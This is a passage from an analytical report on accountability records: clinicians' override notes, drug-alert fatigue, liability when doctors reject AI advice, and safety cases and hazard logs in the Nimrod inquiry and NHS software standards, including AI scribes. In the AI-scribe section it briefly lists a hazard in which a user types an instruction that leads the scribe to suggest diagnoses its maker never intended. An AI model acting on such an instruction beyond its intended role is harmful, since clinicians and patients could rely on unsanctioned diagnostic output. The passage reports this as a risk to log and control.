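The evidence doesn't establish that strict waivers caused the relabeling, but OMB could still narrow the difference between the requirements for waivers and for "not high-impact" determinations. Making waivers easier to get would be the riskier option. The Shuttle program granted waivers routinely, and many then went years without a review. It would be better to make determinations harder to issue and easier to check. The chief AI officer could sign each one, publish the reason and renew it every year, as with a waiver. For HHS that would have meant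 13 signatures. Agencies should also leave the old safeguard entries in the inventory when they lower a system's label.

Independent reviewers should then test a sample of uses, including some that never reached the presumed list. A reviewer who doesn't know a tool's current label could watch officials use it for a day and decide whether its output was a principal basis for what they did. If reviewers disagreed with most of the "not high-impact" labels, Anex-Ries's suspicion would look justified. If they agreed with nearly all of them, the agencies would have good evidence that their early labels had been too cautious.

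## Notes that doctors write when they override an alert or a recommendation

An override note is a clinician's recorded reason for departing from an alert, a guideline or a recommendation. It covers one decision about one patient, whereas a waiver or an authorization covers a whole system, often for years. If hospital software warns that two drugs interact, a doctor might order both anyway and write "patient has taken this combination for years". The doctor who writes the note also makes the decision, so an investigator can easily identify the risk owner. The doctor writes the note while the order can still be canceled, but may be rushed because other patients are waiting.

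Override notes, unlike Shuttle waivers, are common enough to study with randomized trials and large samples. The results depend heavily on how often doctors have to write the notes and on the quality of the advice they override.

### A trial of written reasons for antibiotics

Antibiotics don't work against viruses, which cause colds, influenza and most acute bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them for these illnesses. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested three ways of discouraging this. The trial enrolled 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and randomly assigned each practice to none, one, two or all three of the methods for 18 months. Every clinician received education on the prescribing guidelines.

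The researchers called one method "accountable justification". When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, a prompt appeared with a box for a written reason. The reason went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the record showed "No justification given". A clinician who canceled the order did not have to write anything.

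The other two methods were an on-screen list of alternative treatments and a monthly email comparing each clinician's prescribing with the best performers'. The researchers then stopped all the methods and tracked prescribing for another year, covering 7,489 more visits, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The table shows the share of visits for these illnesses that ended with an antibiotic prescription. The follow-up analysis re-estimated the rates, so its starting figures differ slightly from those at month 18.

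| Method | Start of trial | Month 18 | Start of follow-up | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Prescribing fell by 18 percentage points with written justification and by 11 points in the control group, so the notes account for a drop of about 7 points, which is still a large effect. The reduction relative to the control group was also statistically significant for peer comparison, but not for suggested alternatives.

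Most of the benefit of the notes disappeared within a year of the prompts' removal. The gap between the justification and control groups shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. The gap for peer comparison was still significant, at 5.5 points. The researchers suggested that clinicians may have quickly noticed the missing prompts, while the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) points out that all the clinicians were volunteers from selected practices. Less willing doctors might have responded differently.

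An earlier pilot of the same three methods, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found that the notes had no significant effect on antibiotic prescribing for these illnesses. Prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all groups combined, which left little room for any one method to show an additional effect.

### Explanations for the fall in prescribing

The trial showed that the notes reduced recorded prescribing, but not why. Clinicians may have thought harder about whether the patient needed the drug. They may have disliked a colleague reading a weak reason, or finding "No justification given" in the record. Or they may have canceled the order because that was quicker than typing. In the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the researchers wrote that they had designed all three methods to exploit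 "irrational (but predictable)" patterns of behavior, so they were not relying on reflection alone. The rebound also fits embarrassment or effort better than learning, because clinicians who had learned from the notes that antibiotics don't help a cold would have had no reason to start prescribing them again.

Some clinicians may have changed the diagnosis instead of the treatment. The trial measured prescribing only for illnesses that do not call for antibiotics. A clinician who wanted to prescribe an antibiotic could record pneumonia instead of bronchitis, and the trial would then count neither the visit nor the prescription.

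Relabeling about 7% of visits could explain the whole effect of the notes, even if the same number of patients took antibiotics. If the justification group's rate had fallen by 11 points, as the control group's did, it would have ended at 12.2%, or 122 prescriptions per 1,000 visits. If clinicians had then moved 74 of the visits with prescriptions to another diagnosis, 48 prescriptions would remain in 926 visits, which is 5.2%, the rate the trial found. The rebound after the prompts ended does not rule this out, because clinicians would also have stopped relabeling then.

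Counting antibiotics for all respiratory illnesses together is a way to check for relabeling, which cannot change that total. In the pilot, this combined rate fell from 38.7% to 24.2%. Doctors in the pilot did prescribe less, but the fall across all the groups cannot be credited to the notes. For the main trial, the most useful comparison would be between the combined rates in practices with and without the justification prompt.

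### Drug alerts and stock reasons

Prescribing software in hospitals checks each order against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines, and shows an alert if it finds a possible problem. To override the alert, the doctor typically picks a reason from a menu or types one. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

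Pharmacists and physicians who later reviewed the records judged many of those overrides appropriate, from 29% to 100% depending on the study. The share was at least 63% for drug-allergy alerts, but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. The results varied partly because each study developed its own criteria. Reviewers also considered the doctor's stated reason, so a plausible reason could make an override seem more appropriate than it was. Only 5 of the 23 studies examined whether patients were harmed.

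The recorded reasons contain little information about the patient. The most common in the review were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* covers a year in which doctors overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts. Three stock phrases accounted for 87% of the reasons, and the most common, "Interaction noted, will take precautions", doesn't identify the allergy or specify the precautions. Doctors overrode alerts about life-threatening reactions almost as often, 98.5% of the time.

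Sometimes the record contains no reason. Doctors at two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and 68% of the entries they typed were meaningless characters (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*). At the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 13% of overrides had no reason and only 0.6% had one in the doctor's own words.

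A doctor can also record a tidy reason for a bad decision. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts in primary care and judged 158 of them, or 32%, inappropriate. The dangers included sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction. For 44% of the 496 overrides, the doctors chose the reason "will monitor as recommended". A hospital could check whether they kept that promise by looking for the follow-up appointment or blood test. The doctors chose "other" 98 times but explained it only 18 times.

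Menus make it easier to choose a reason that isn't true. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* reviews research on a similar record, the stated purpose of a prescription. In one study, the odds that the purpose was accurate were a quarter as high when prescribers picked it from a list as when they typed it. But typing doesn't fully solve the problem, because prescribers elsewhere had entered nonsense to get past an approval screen for antibiotics.

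### How alert fatigue produces boilerplate

Alert fatigue means that people pay less attention to warnings because they see too many that don't matter. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large hospital where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later classed 92% of these alerts as clinically insignificant, which leaves about 4 per admission that deserved attention.

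If a doctor there spent 30 seconds writing an honest reason for each override, it would take 24 minutes per admission, 22 of them on alerts that didn't matter. Choosing a stock phrase in two seconds would cut the total to under two minutes. A doctor with a full ward will choose the phrase, and soon will choose it before reading the alert. The same words then go on the four alerts that mattered, so an investigator cannot tell from the record which overrides the doctor had thought about.

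Some evidence supports this account. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined warnings about drugs and kidney function. Prescribers who had received 20 alerts or fewer overrode 70% of them on average, while those who had received more than 20 overrode 90.5%. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of overrides appropriate, and the heaviest overriders did slightly worse than the rest. This counts against another possible explanation for the higher override rate, that doctors who see many such alerts may treat more kidney patients and know better when a drug is safe.

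Doctors therefore need fewer and better alerts if they are to write better reasons. The hospital with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it to show 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted the new version more readily. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, but the researchers had deliberately sampled drugs whose alerts doctors often ignored.

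Doctors can respond very differently to a narrow alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down some common painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of these alerts. Of the 882 they overrode, 845 concerned patients who had taken such painkillers before. When the patient had no such history, doctors accepted 96%. The overrides probably meant that the doctor knew the patient had tolerated the drug. Doctors can also write useful comments when an alert is specific. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, some who overrode a blood-pressure alert explained that another physician was responsible for treating the problem or that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended medicine.

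The antibiotic prompt avoided most causes of alert fatigue. It appeared only when a clinician went against a well-supported guideline, and the clinician had to write a sentence instead of clicking.

### When having to justify a decision improves it

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed psychology experiments on people who expected to explain their judgments to someone else. They concluded that this expectation makes people more careful and self-critical only under narrow conditions. Before they make up their minds, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves, because those who have already committed to a decision tend to put their effort into defending it. The audience must be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached the decision than in how it turned out.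 People must also not know what the audience thinks, because they tend to adopt its view if they do.

Override notes meet few of these conditions. The doctor has already chosen a drug when the alert appears, and the screen shows the hospital's view. Lerner and Tetlock's conclusions suggest that some doctors would give in and others would write something defensive. That is roughly what happened. Many clinicians in the antibiotic trial followed the guideline until the prompts stopped, and doctors in the drug-alert studies used stock phrases.

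Later experiments show that what people have to answer for also matters. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants carried out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy were less likely to make an error by following the aid.

Judging people by how they decide does not always work better than judging them by the result. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) followed more than a thousand forecasters for ten months. Those who answered for their results became more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, although the second group was better at sharing useful knowledge. Forecasters learn whether they were right, but a doctor who overrides an alert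 often never does, because another doctor sees the patient next or nobody connects a later illness with the drug. A hospital could get more out of override notes if it sent doctors the outcomes of a sample of their overrides.

The most relevant experiment for AI is Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec's *Think Before You Accept* (2026), in which university students each wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound, and four contained deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion, and about half also had to write a reason for every acceptance or rejection.

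| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The students who gave reasons accepted about one fewer of the four flawed suggestions on average, and they were no less willing to accept good ones. They took part anonymously, so writing a reason cannot work only through fear of exposure. The extra time or thought must have helped.

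The reasons were often poor. Students accepted flawed advice with comments like "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same comment, "Not really necessary". A poor note can evidently accompany a better decision. But this was a single exercise with eight decisions, and the antibiotic trial and the drug-alert studies give reason to doubt that students would still take as much care after hundreds of decisions.

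### Disagreeing with AI on the record

Clinicians who work with AI also worry that the software keeps its own copy of the advice they rejected. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, participants feared the legal consequences of disagreeing with an AI recommendation, especially if the recommendation was also in the patient's electronic record. Physicians in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, on psychiatric care, were similarly wary.

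Of the 20 professionals in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, only three worried about the legal effects of not following AI, while two expected AI tools to help them document better reasons, which could protect them. Cardiologists surveyed in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* most often said they would order more investigations if AI contradicted their judgment. That may be good medicine, since a disagreement suggests that one of the two is wrong. It may also be a way to avoid sole responsibility for rejecting the advice, and the patient has to undergo the extra tests.

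Some hospitals already require more explanation for disagreement than for agreement. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a hospital ward in Shenzhen where a language model proposes a "syndrome", the diagnostic category that guides treatment in traditional Chinese medicine. A physician with at least three years' experience reviews each proposal and can accept it, modify it and record a reason, or reject it and write a replacement. The AI system logs every override for audit. These precautions are sensible, but they make accepting a proposal less work than overriding it, and less likely to be scrutinized.

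*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues that when a doctor reviews a recommendation and does something else, the override is expert feedback on a real case, which developers could use to train the AI. This is persuasive for the painkiller alert, where overrides clearly reflected the patient's history, but much less so when a doctor has already clicked the same phrase 40 times that day. Fear of liability would distort the data further, because the log would record doctors as agreeing when they gave in to advice they thought was wrong.

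### How mock jurors judge a doctor who overrode AI

Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached court, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) described a doctor choosing a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. About 1,350 US adults rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less blame.

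Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and added German adults and German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. The average ratings are easiest to compare when they are grouped by the dose the patient received:

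| Dose given | Doctor's response to AI | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overrode it | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Followed it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Overrode it | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In every group, the doctor who overrode the AI got a lower rating than one who gave the same dose on its advice. Even giving the standard dose did not fully protect a doctor who had rejected the AI's advice to give the higher one. However, the penalty among US adults fell by two-thirds, from 1.2 points in 2020 to 0.4 in 2023. People may have become more skeptical of AI, or the two surveys may have recruited different kinds of people. The overall pattern did recur, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize, but the drop also matters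 to a doctor deciding how much to worry.

Experiments on missed diagnoses found a larger penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged a hypothetical case where a radiologist missed a patient's brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was 50% if the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% if the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Participants were more lenient when they knew how often the AI makes mistakes. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once participants knew how often the AI wrongly clears a scan.

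The same group then varied how the radiologist worked. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 74.7% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. The share fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing that result. The radiologist's conclusion and the harm were the same in both cases, so participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for thinking independently.

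That result suggests override notes might help doctors, since a specific reason is also evidence of independent thought, but none of these experiments varied whether the doctor had written a note. A note could help the defense by showing care, or help the patient's lawyer by proving that the doctor saw the warning and dismissed it. A note saying "Will monitor as recommended" would be particularly damaging if no monitoring followed.

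Mock jurors also read a short summary by themselves, without hearing witnesses or discussing the case, and most real claims settle before trial. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a doctor is not liable merely for declining to follow an AI prediction, which would make the law more forgiving than the ratings suggest. Real cases may soon provide better evidence. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

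### Whether notes for disagreement alone push doctors to agree

The antibiotic trial is the best evidence that having to write a note discourages doctors from overriding a recommendation. Only clinicians who departed from the guideline had to write one, and fewer of them departed from it, at least on paper. The trial was designed to have this effect, which was desirable because the guideline was nearly always right. The same rule attached to an AI tool would discourage doctors from rejecting its bad advice as well as its good advice. Liability adds to the pressure. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, who co-authored the radiology experiments, as saying that radiologists have many incentives not to disagree with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he said.

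Whether this pressure harms patients depends on how often the AI is right when a doctor disagrees with it. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (October 2026) gives enough data for a rough estimate for one tool. Clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 379 of those final diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and 33 of those final diagnoses were correct. The AI was therefore right in between 76% and 90% of the disagreements.

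The case for pushing clinicians to agree is weaker than these numbers suggest, because most of the clinicians who disagreed had already changed their minds without having to write anything. Extra pressure could only affect the remaining 104 cases. If every clinician in those cases had accepted the AI's diagnosis, they would have corrected up to 71 diagnoses and replaced 33 correct ones with wrong ones. Whether that would do more good than harm depends on how serious each mistake would be, and with a less accurate tool the new errors could easily outnumber the corrections.

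Requiring doctors to give a reason when they agree as well would remove the imbalance. *Augmentation or erosion?* supports the advice that clinicians should record why they accepted a recommendation as well as why they rejected one, and students in a study by Tao and colleagues made better decisions under such a rule. If a busy ward applied the rule to every decision, though, doctors would soon be writing "agree with AI" thousands of times a week. A hospital could instead require a reason for a random tenth of decisions, whether the doctor agreed or not, and no note for the rest.

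Doctors could record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, as the clinicians in the ear study did. The record would then show whenever a doctor changed their mind, including when the AI's answer led them to abandon a correct diagnosis. This takes extra time and does not suit every tool. A doctor who uses a chatbot to summarize a patient's care, as some at Veterans Affairs do, has no earlier summary to compare with the draft.

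Researchers could test these options much as they tested the antibiotic notes, by randomly assigning doctors to write no notes, notes only when they disagree with the AI, or notes on a random sample of all their decisions. The doctors would work through simulated cases with errors planted in the AI's advice. The important results would be how many of the errors doctors accepted, how much correct advice they rejected, and whether either number changed after several months of writing notes.

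## Safety cases and hazard logs: the Nimrod aircraft and AI in the NHS

A safety case is a written argument that a whole system is safe enough for a stated use, and it has to establish far more than an override note does. Nuclear and railway engineers wrote safety cases long before AI companies began preparing them for their most capable models. England's National Health Service (NHS) expects them for software used in patient care, including AI tools that write up consultations.

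### One hazard from log to signature

A safety case starts from a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could cause harm and the safeguards and remaining risk for each. The author turns the log into claims and justifies each one with an argument supported by evidence such as test results.

Suppose a hospital wants to extend its prescribing software from adult wards to a children's ward. During testing, a doctor tries to order dalteparin, a blood thinner, for a child who weighs 15 kg and needs 1,500 units. The menu offers only adult doses, so the doctor has to pick 15,000 units and delete a zero. A busy colleague could easily forget. The team adds the hazard to its log and works through it:

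| Step | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A child receives an adult dose of dalteparin |
| Cause | Doctors must edit an adult dose by hand |
| Possible harm | Bleeding in the brain, death |
| First safeguard | The software blocks doses above a limit based on the child's weight |
| Test result | The block works, but not if nobody has entered a weight |
| Second safeguard | The software refuses any order for a child without a recorded weight |
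| Remaining risk | Someone enters the wrong weight, which makes the limit wrong too |

The claim in the safety case would be that doctors cannot order adult doses of dalteparin for children by mistake unless the recorded weight is wrong. The argument would be that the two safeguards cover every other known way the error could happen, and the evidence would be the tests. A clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in software risk, approves the document. The hospital's executives then decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and if they decide it is not, the ward keeps its paper charts.

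### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The UK government commissioned an inquiry from the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for it, and that the defense company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

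BAE did the work between 2001 and 2004. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. An open hazard still needs work. Nobody can accept the risk of an unclassified hazard, because it has no risk rating. An official at the ministry with no engineering training could have seen that the job was unfinished by counting the entries.

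The fire probably began when escaping fuel touched a hot air duct. That hazard was in the log, and the ministry's team had rated it tolerable.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. A long record of safe flying is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems, because a fault that destroys one aircraft every 20 years on average has about a 22% chance of destroying none in 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts the review's observation that, on the day before *Challenger* exploded, someone looking only at past incidents could have considered the Shuttle safe.

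Haddon-Cave called the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). He could still use it as evidence, because BAE's own labels showed how much work the company had left undone. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), issued the day after the review appeared, BAE apologized and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures.

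Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" to remind the people writing them that their job was to manage risk rather than assume safety. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he also wanted them to be succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown". The ministry would have found the last requirement the hardest to meet, because it had relied on a contractor to assess the dangers of its aircraft.

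### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the fault lies in the task of writing a safety case as well as in how people carry it out. One of her criticisms, set out in papers including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team told to show that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways it could be unsafe.

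In the dalteparin case, a team that wanted to prove its dose limit worked might enter a weight and an excessive dose 50 times, see the software block all 50 orders, and honestly report a perfect score. A team that wanted to break the limit would sooner or later leave the weight blank and find the gap.

Defenders of safety cases accept some of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only after development ends. Engineers who start early can still change the design. But Habli and his colleagues accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, citing research that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

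A contributor to the thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, on a safety engineers' mailing list, replies that some companies submit the same material for the same equipment both in civil aviation and to regulators who require safety cases. The contributor sees no sign of systematic bias where safety cases are required. This is a fair point against blaming the safety case format, but it doesn't show that either set of documents is free of bias, since a company wants approval in both places.

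The Nimrod case only partly supports Leveson's argument. The safety case did start from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe, but BAE's engineers also recorded a great deal of unfinished work, and the people who should have acted on it did not. They would probably have been just as complacent about any other kind of document. A sensible precaution is to give someone outside the team the job of showing that the system is unsafe, and to put their findings in the same file.

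### England's two standards

The NHS has had two standards for software safety since 2009. DCB0129 applies to makers, and DCB0160 applies to organizations that deploy their products, such as the trusts that run public hospitals. Each standard requires a clinical safety officer to oversee a hazard log and a safety case. A maker can give the same safety case to all its customers, but every customer must also write its own, because the same software can be safe in one hospital and dangerous in another.

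HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026) reports that NHS England, which runs the health service, told investigators that a hospital trust's safety officer is accountable for "articulating the risk", which means describing the software, its hazards, the safeguards and the residual risk. The executive team then decides whether to go ahead, much as the authorizing official does in a US agency. But some of the people HSSIB interviewed described "grey area[s]" between the two roles. If the officer thinks the executives accepted the risk, and the executives think they only noted the officer's approval, the risk has no owner even though both are named on the record.

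Each organization sets its own rules for which risks it may accept. The example grid in the NHS guidance combines five levels of severity with five levels of likelihood to give a rating from 1 to 5. An organization can accept a 1 without further action, and a 2 if reducing it further would be impractical or cost more than it was worth. It should accept a 3 only if further reduction is impractical, and must reduce a 4 or 5. One child's death counts as "major" harm, so the dalteparin hazard would score 3 at "medium" likelihood and 2 at "very low".

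The grid at least requires teams to justify the middle ratings. Its weakness is that it defines likelihood in words, without rates. "Low", for instance, means that an event could occur but usually won't, which is true of an error in 1 of every 20 orders and also of an error in 1 of every 20,000.

People in the NHS often call the standards mandatory, and the standard NHS contract does require them. The duty in law is weaker. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since given such standards more force:

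| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 7, 2025 | The duty for health bodies becomes "must comply" |
| February 5, 2026 | The law allows a duty of compliance on IT suppliers too |
| June 29 to September 11, 2026 | NHS England consults the public on revising both standards |
| July 2027 | Current information standards cease to be valid |

The stronger duties would take effect only with the revised standards. In 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025, participants wanted the requirements to stay mandatory and to be stricter for riskier products. They also said the standards lacked rules for governing AI.

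A stronger duty will make little difference unless someone enforces it. HSSIB found that NHS England receives no information about whether trusts comply and takes no action if they don't. NHS England staff thought the job belonged to the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals. The commission told HSSIB that it did not enforce the standards. It might be able to confirm that a safety case existed, but was unlikely to assess one because that takes technical skill. The Nimrod had a safety case, so it would have passed a check that only confirmed one existed.

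### AI scribes in consultations

Clinicians in the NHS also use AI scribes like the one at Veterans Affairs. NHS England first published its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* on April 27, 2025. On June 9, its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned that noncompliant scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reports that he ordered NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet the standards.

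The warning restated that a practice must complete a safety assessment under DCB0160 before it deploys a scribe. It also made the organization or person using a noncompliant product liable for it, according to Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), advice from a committee that represents family doctors. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) wrote in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that the warning had exposed how many clinicians did not know their legal obligations. The warning was a rare case of a national body using missing safety documents as grounds to halt deployments, although it came when the products were already in wide use.

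In the guidance, now in its second version, NHS England tells organizations to obtain the supplier's safety case and to write their own, with a hazard log and a monitoring plan. It limits pilots to four months and, unlike the US government, does not exempt them. It describes hazards specific enough to enter directly in a log. An AI scribe might record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis, leave out something critical, or misunderstand a regional accent. A user might also type an instruction that leads the scribe to suggest a diagnosis, which its maker never intended it to do.

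The main safeguard against most of these is that the clinician reviews and approves each note. The guidance also lists overreliance by users as a risk, and overreliance would weaken that review. A team could list 20 different errors in a log, write "clinician reviews the note" beside each, and appear to have 20 protections when it has only one. If clinicians stop reading carefully, that protection fails for all 20 errors at once. The log should therefore have a separate row for poor review, with its own test.

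To help buyers, NHS England opened a registry of scribe suppliers in January 2026. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. It states plainly that it does not endorse the listed suppliers, but buyers may overlook this. HSSIB found that people assumed a product was good or safe because it was on an NHS purchasing framework, which also relies on suppliers' own declarations. For some other products, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, its own safety group reviews the maker's hazard log and safety case before issuing a "Clinical Authority to Release". Reviewing scribes the same way would cost more, but it would save hundreds of organizations from each having to judge the same document.

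### How many NHS tools have the documents

*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) reports the first count of NHS tools with safety cases. In February and March 2025, the researchers sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 trusts and regional health boards in England. By June, 204 (85%) had answered, and 178 of these had said how many tools they used, for a total of 14,747. This total counts a product once for each organization that used it, because each organization needs its own safety case for the product.

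| Safety cases on file | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's and user organization's | 1,612 of 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Maker's only | 746 of 8,560 | 8.7% |
| User organization's only | 415 of 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 of 8,536 | 70.1% |

The totals differ because some organizations did not answer every question. In the median organization, 25.6% of the tools had both documents. Thirteen organizations reported both for every tool they used, and 16 had neither for any tool.

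The researchers conclude that more than 10,000 tools lack documented assurance. They extrapolated that figure to all 14,747, since organizations reported only 5,982. The request also defined a health IT system so broadly that it included clerical software, as the reply from Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025) shows. Some of the missing safety cases may therefore concern systems that pose little risk of harm. Organizations read the definition differently, because their counts ranged from none to 1,115. Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust, which had both documents for 11 of its roughly 135 systems, warned in its reply that its count might not match other trusts'.

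The researchers did not judge the quality of the existing safety cases. They acknowledge that some organizations minimally adapt a template or adopt another organization's document unchanged, so the 17.3% includes an unknown amount of boilerplate. Two of the researchers also sell clinical safety services, and would gain if the NHS took the standards more seriously. But even if half of the 5,982 tools with no documents were harmless clerical systems, nearly 3,000 others would still have had nothing on file.

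Some trusts said they review old systems only after a serious incident or during an upgrade. A council of safety officers has defended giving these systems lower priority, arguing that they are likely to be less risky if they have run for years without problems. This resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". Oskrochi and colleagues give counterexamples, including a coding error in one version of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates patients' risk of heart disease. The error went uncorrected for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. Nobody had reported a problem because incorrect risk scores are hard to recognise.

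Most trusts have too few people to catch up quickly. A follow-up study, described in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026), found that the average trust had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers. The average trust in the first study had 107 tools. If a full-time officer works 220 days a year, each tool gets fewer than three of those days, and many officers fit this work around another job. Officers should therefore start with the tools that could do the most harm and leave the clerical systems until last.

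### A tenfold overdose

The dalteparin hazard has occurred in practice. *Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by HSIB, the predecessor of HSSIB, describes a four-year-old girl weighing 15.2 kg who received 15,000 units instead of 1,500 five times in one weekend. A scan then showed a new bleed in her brain. HSIB examined the software maker's safety case, so the report gives a rare view of such a document after harm.

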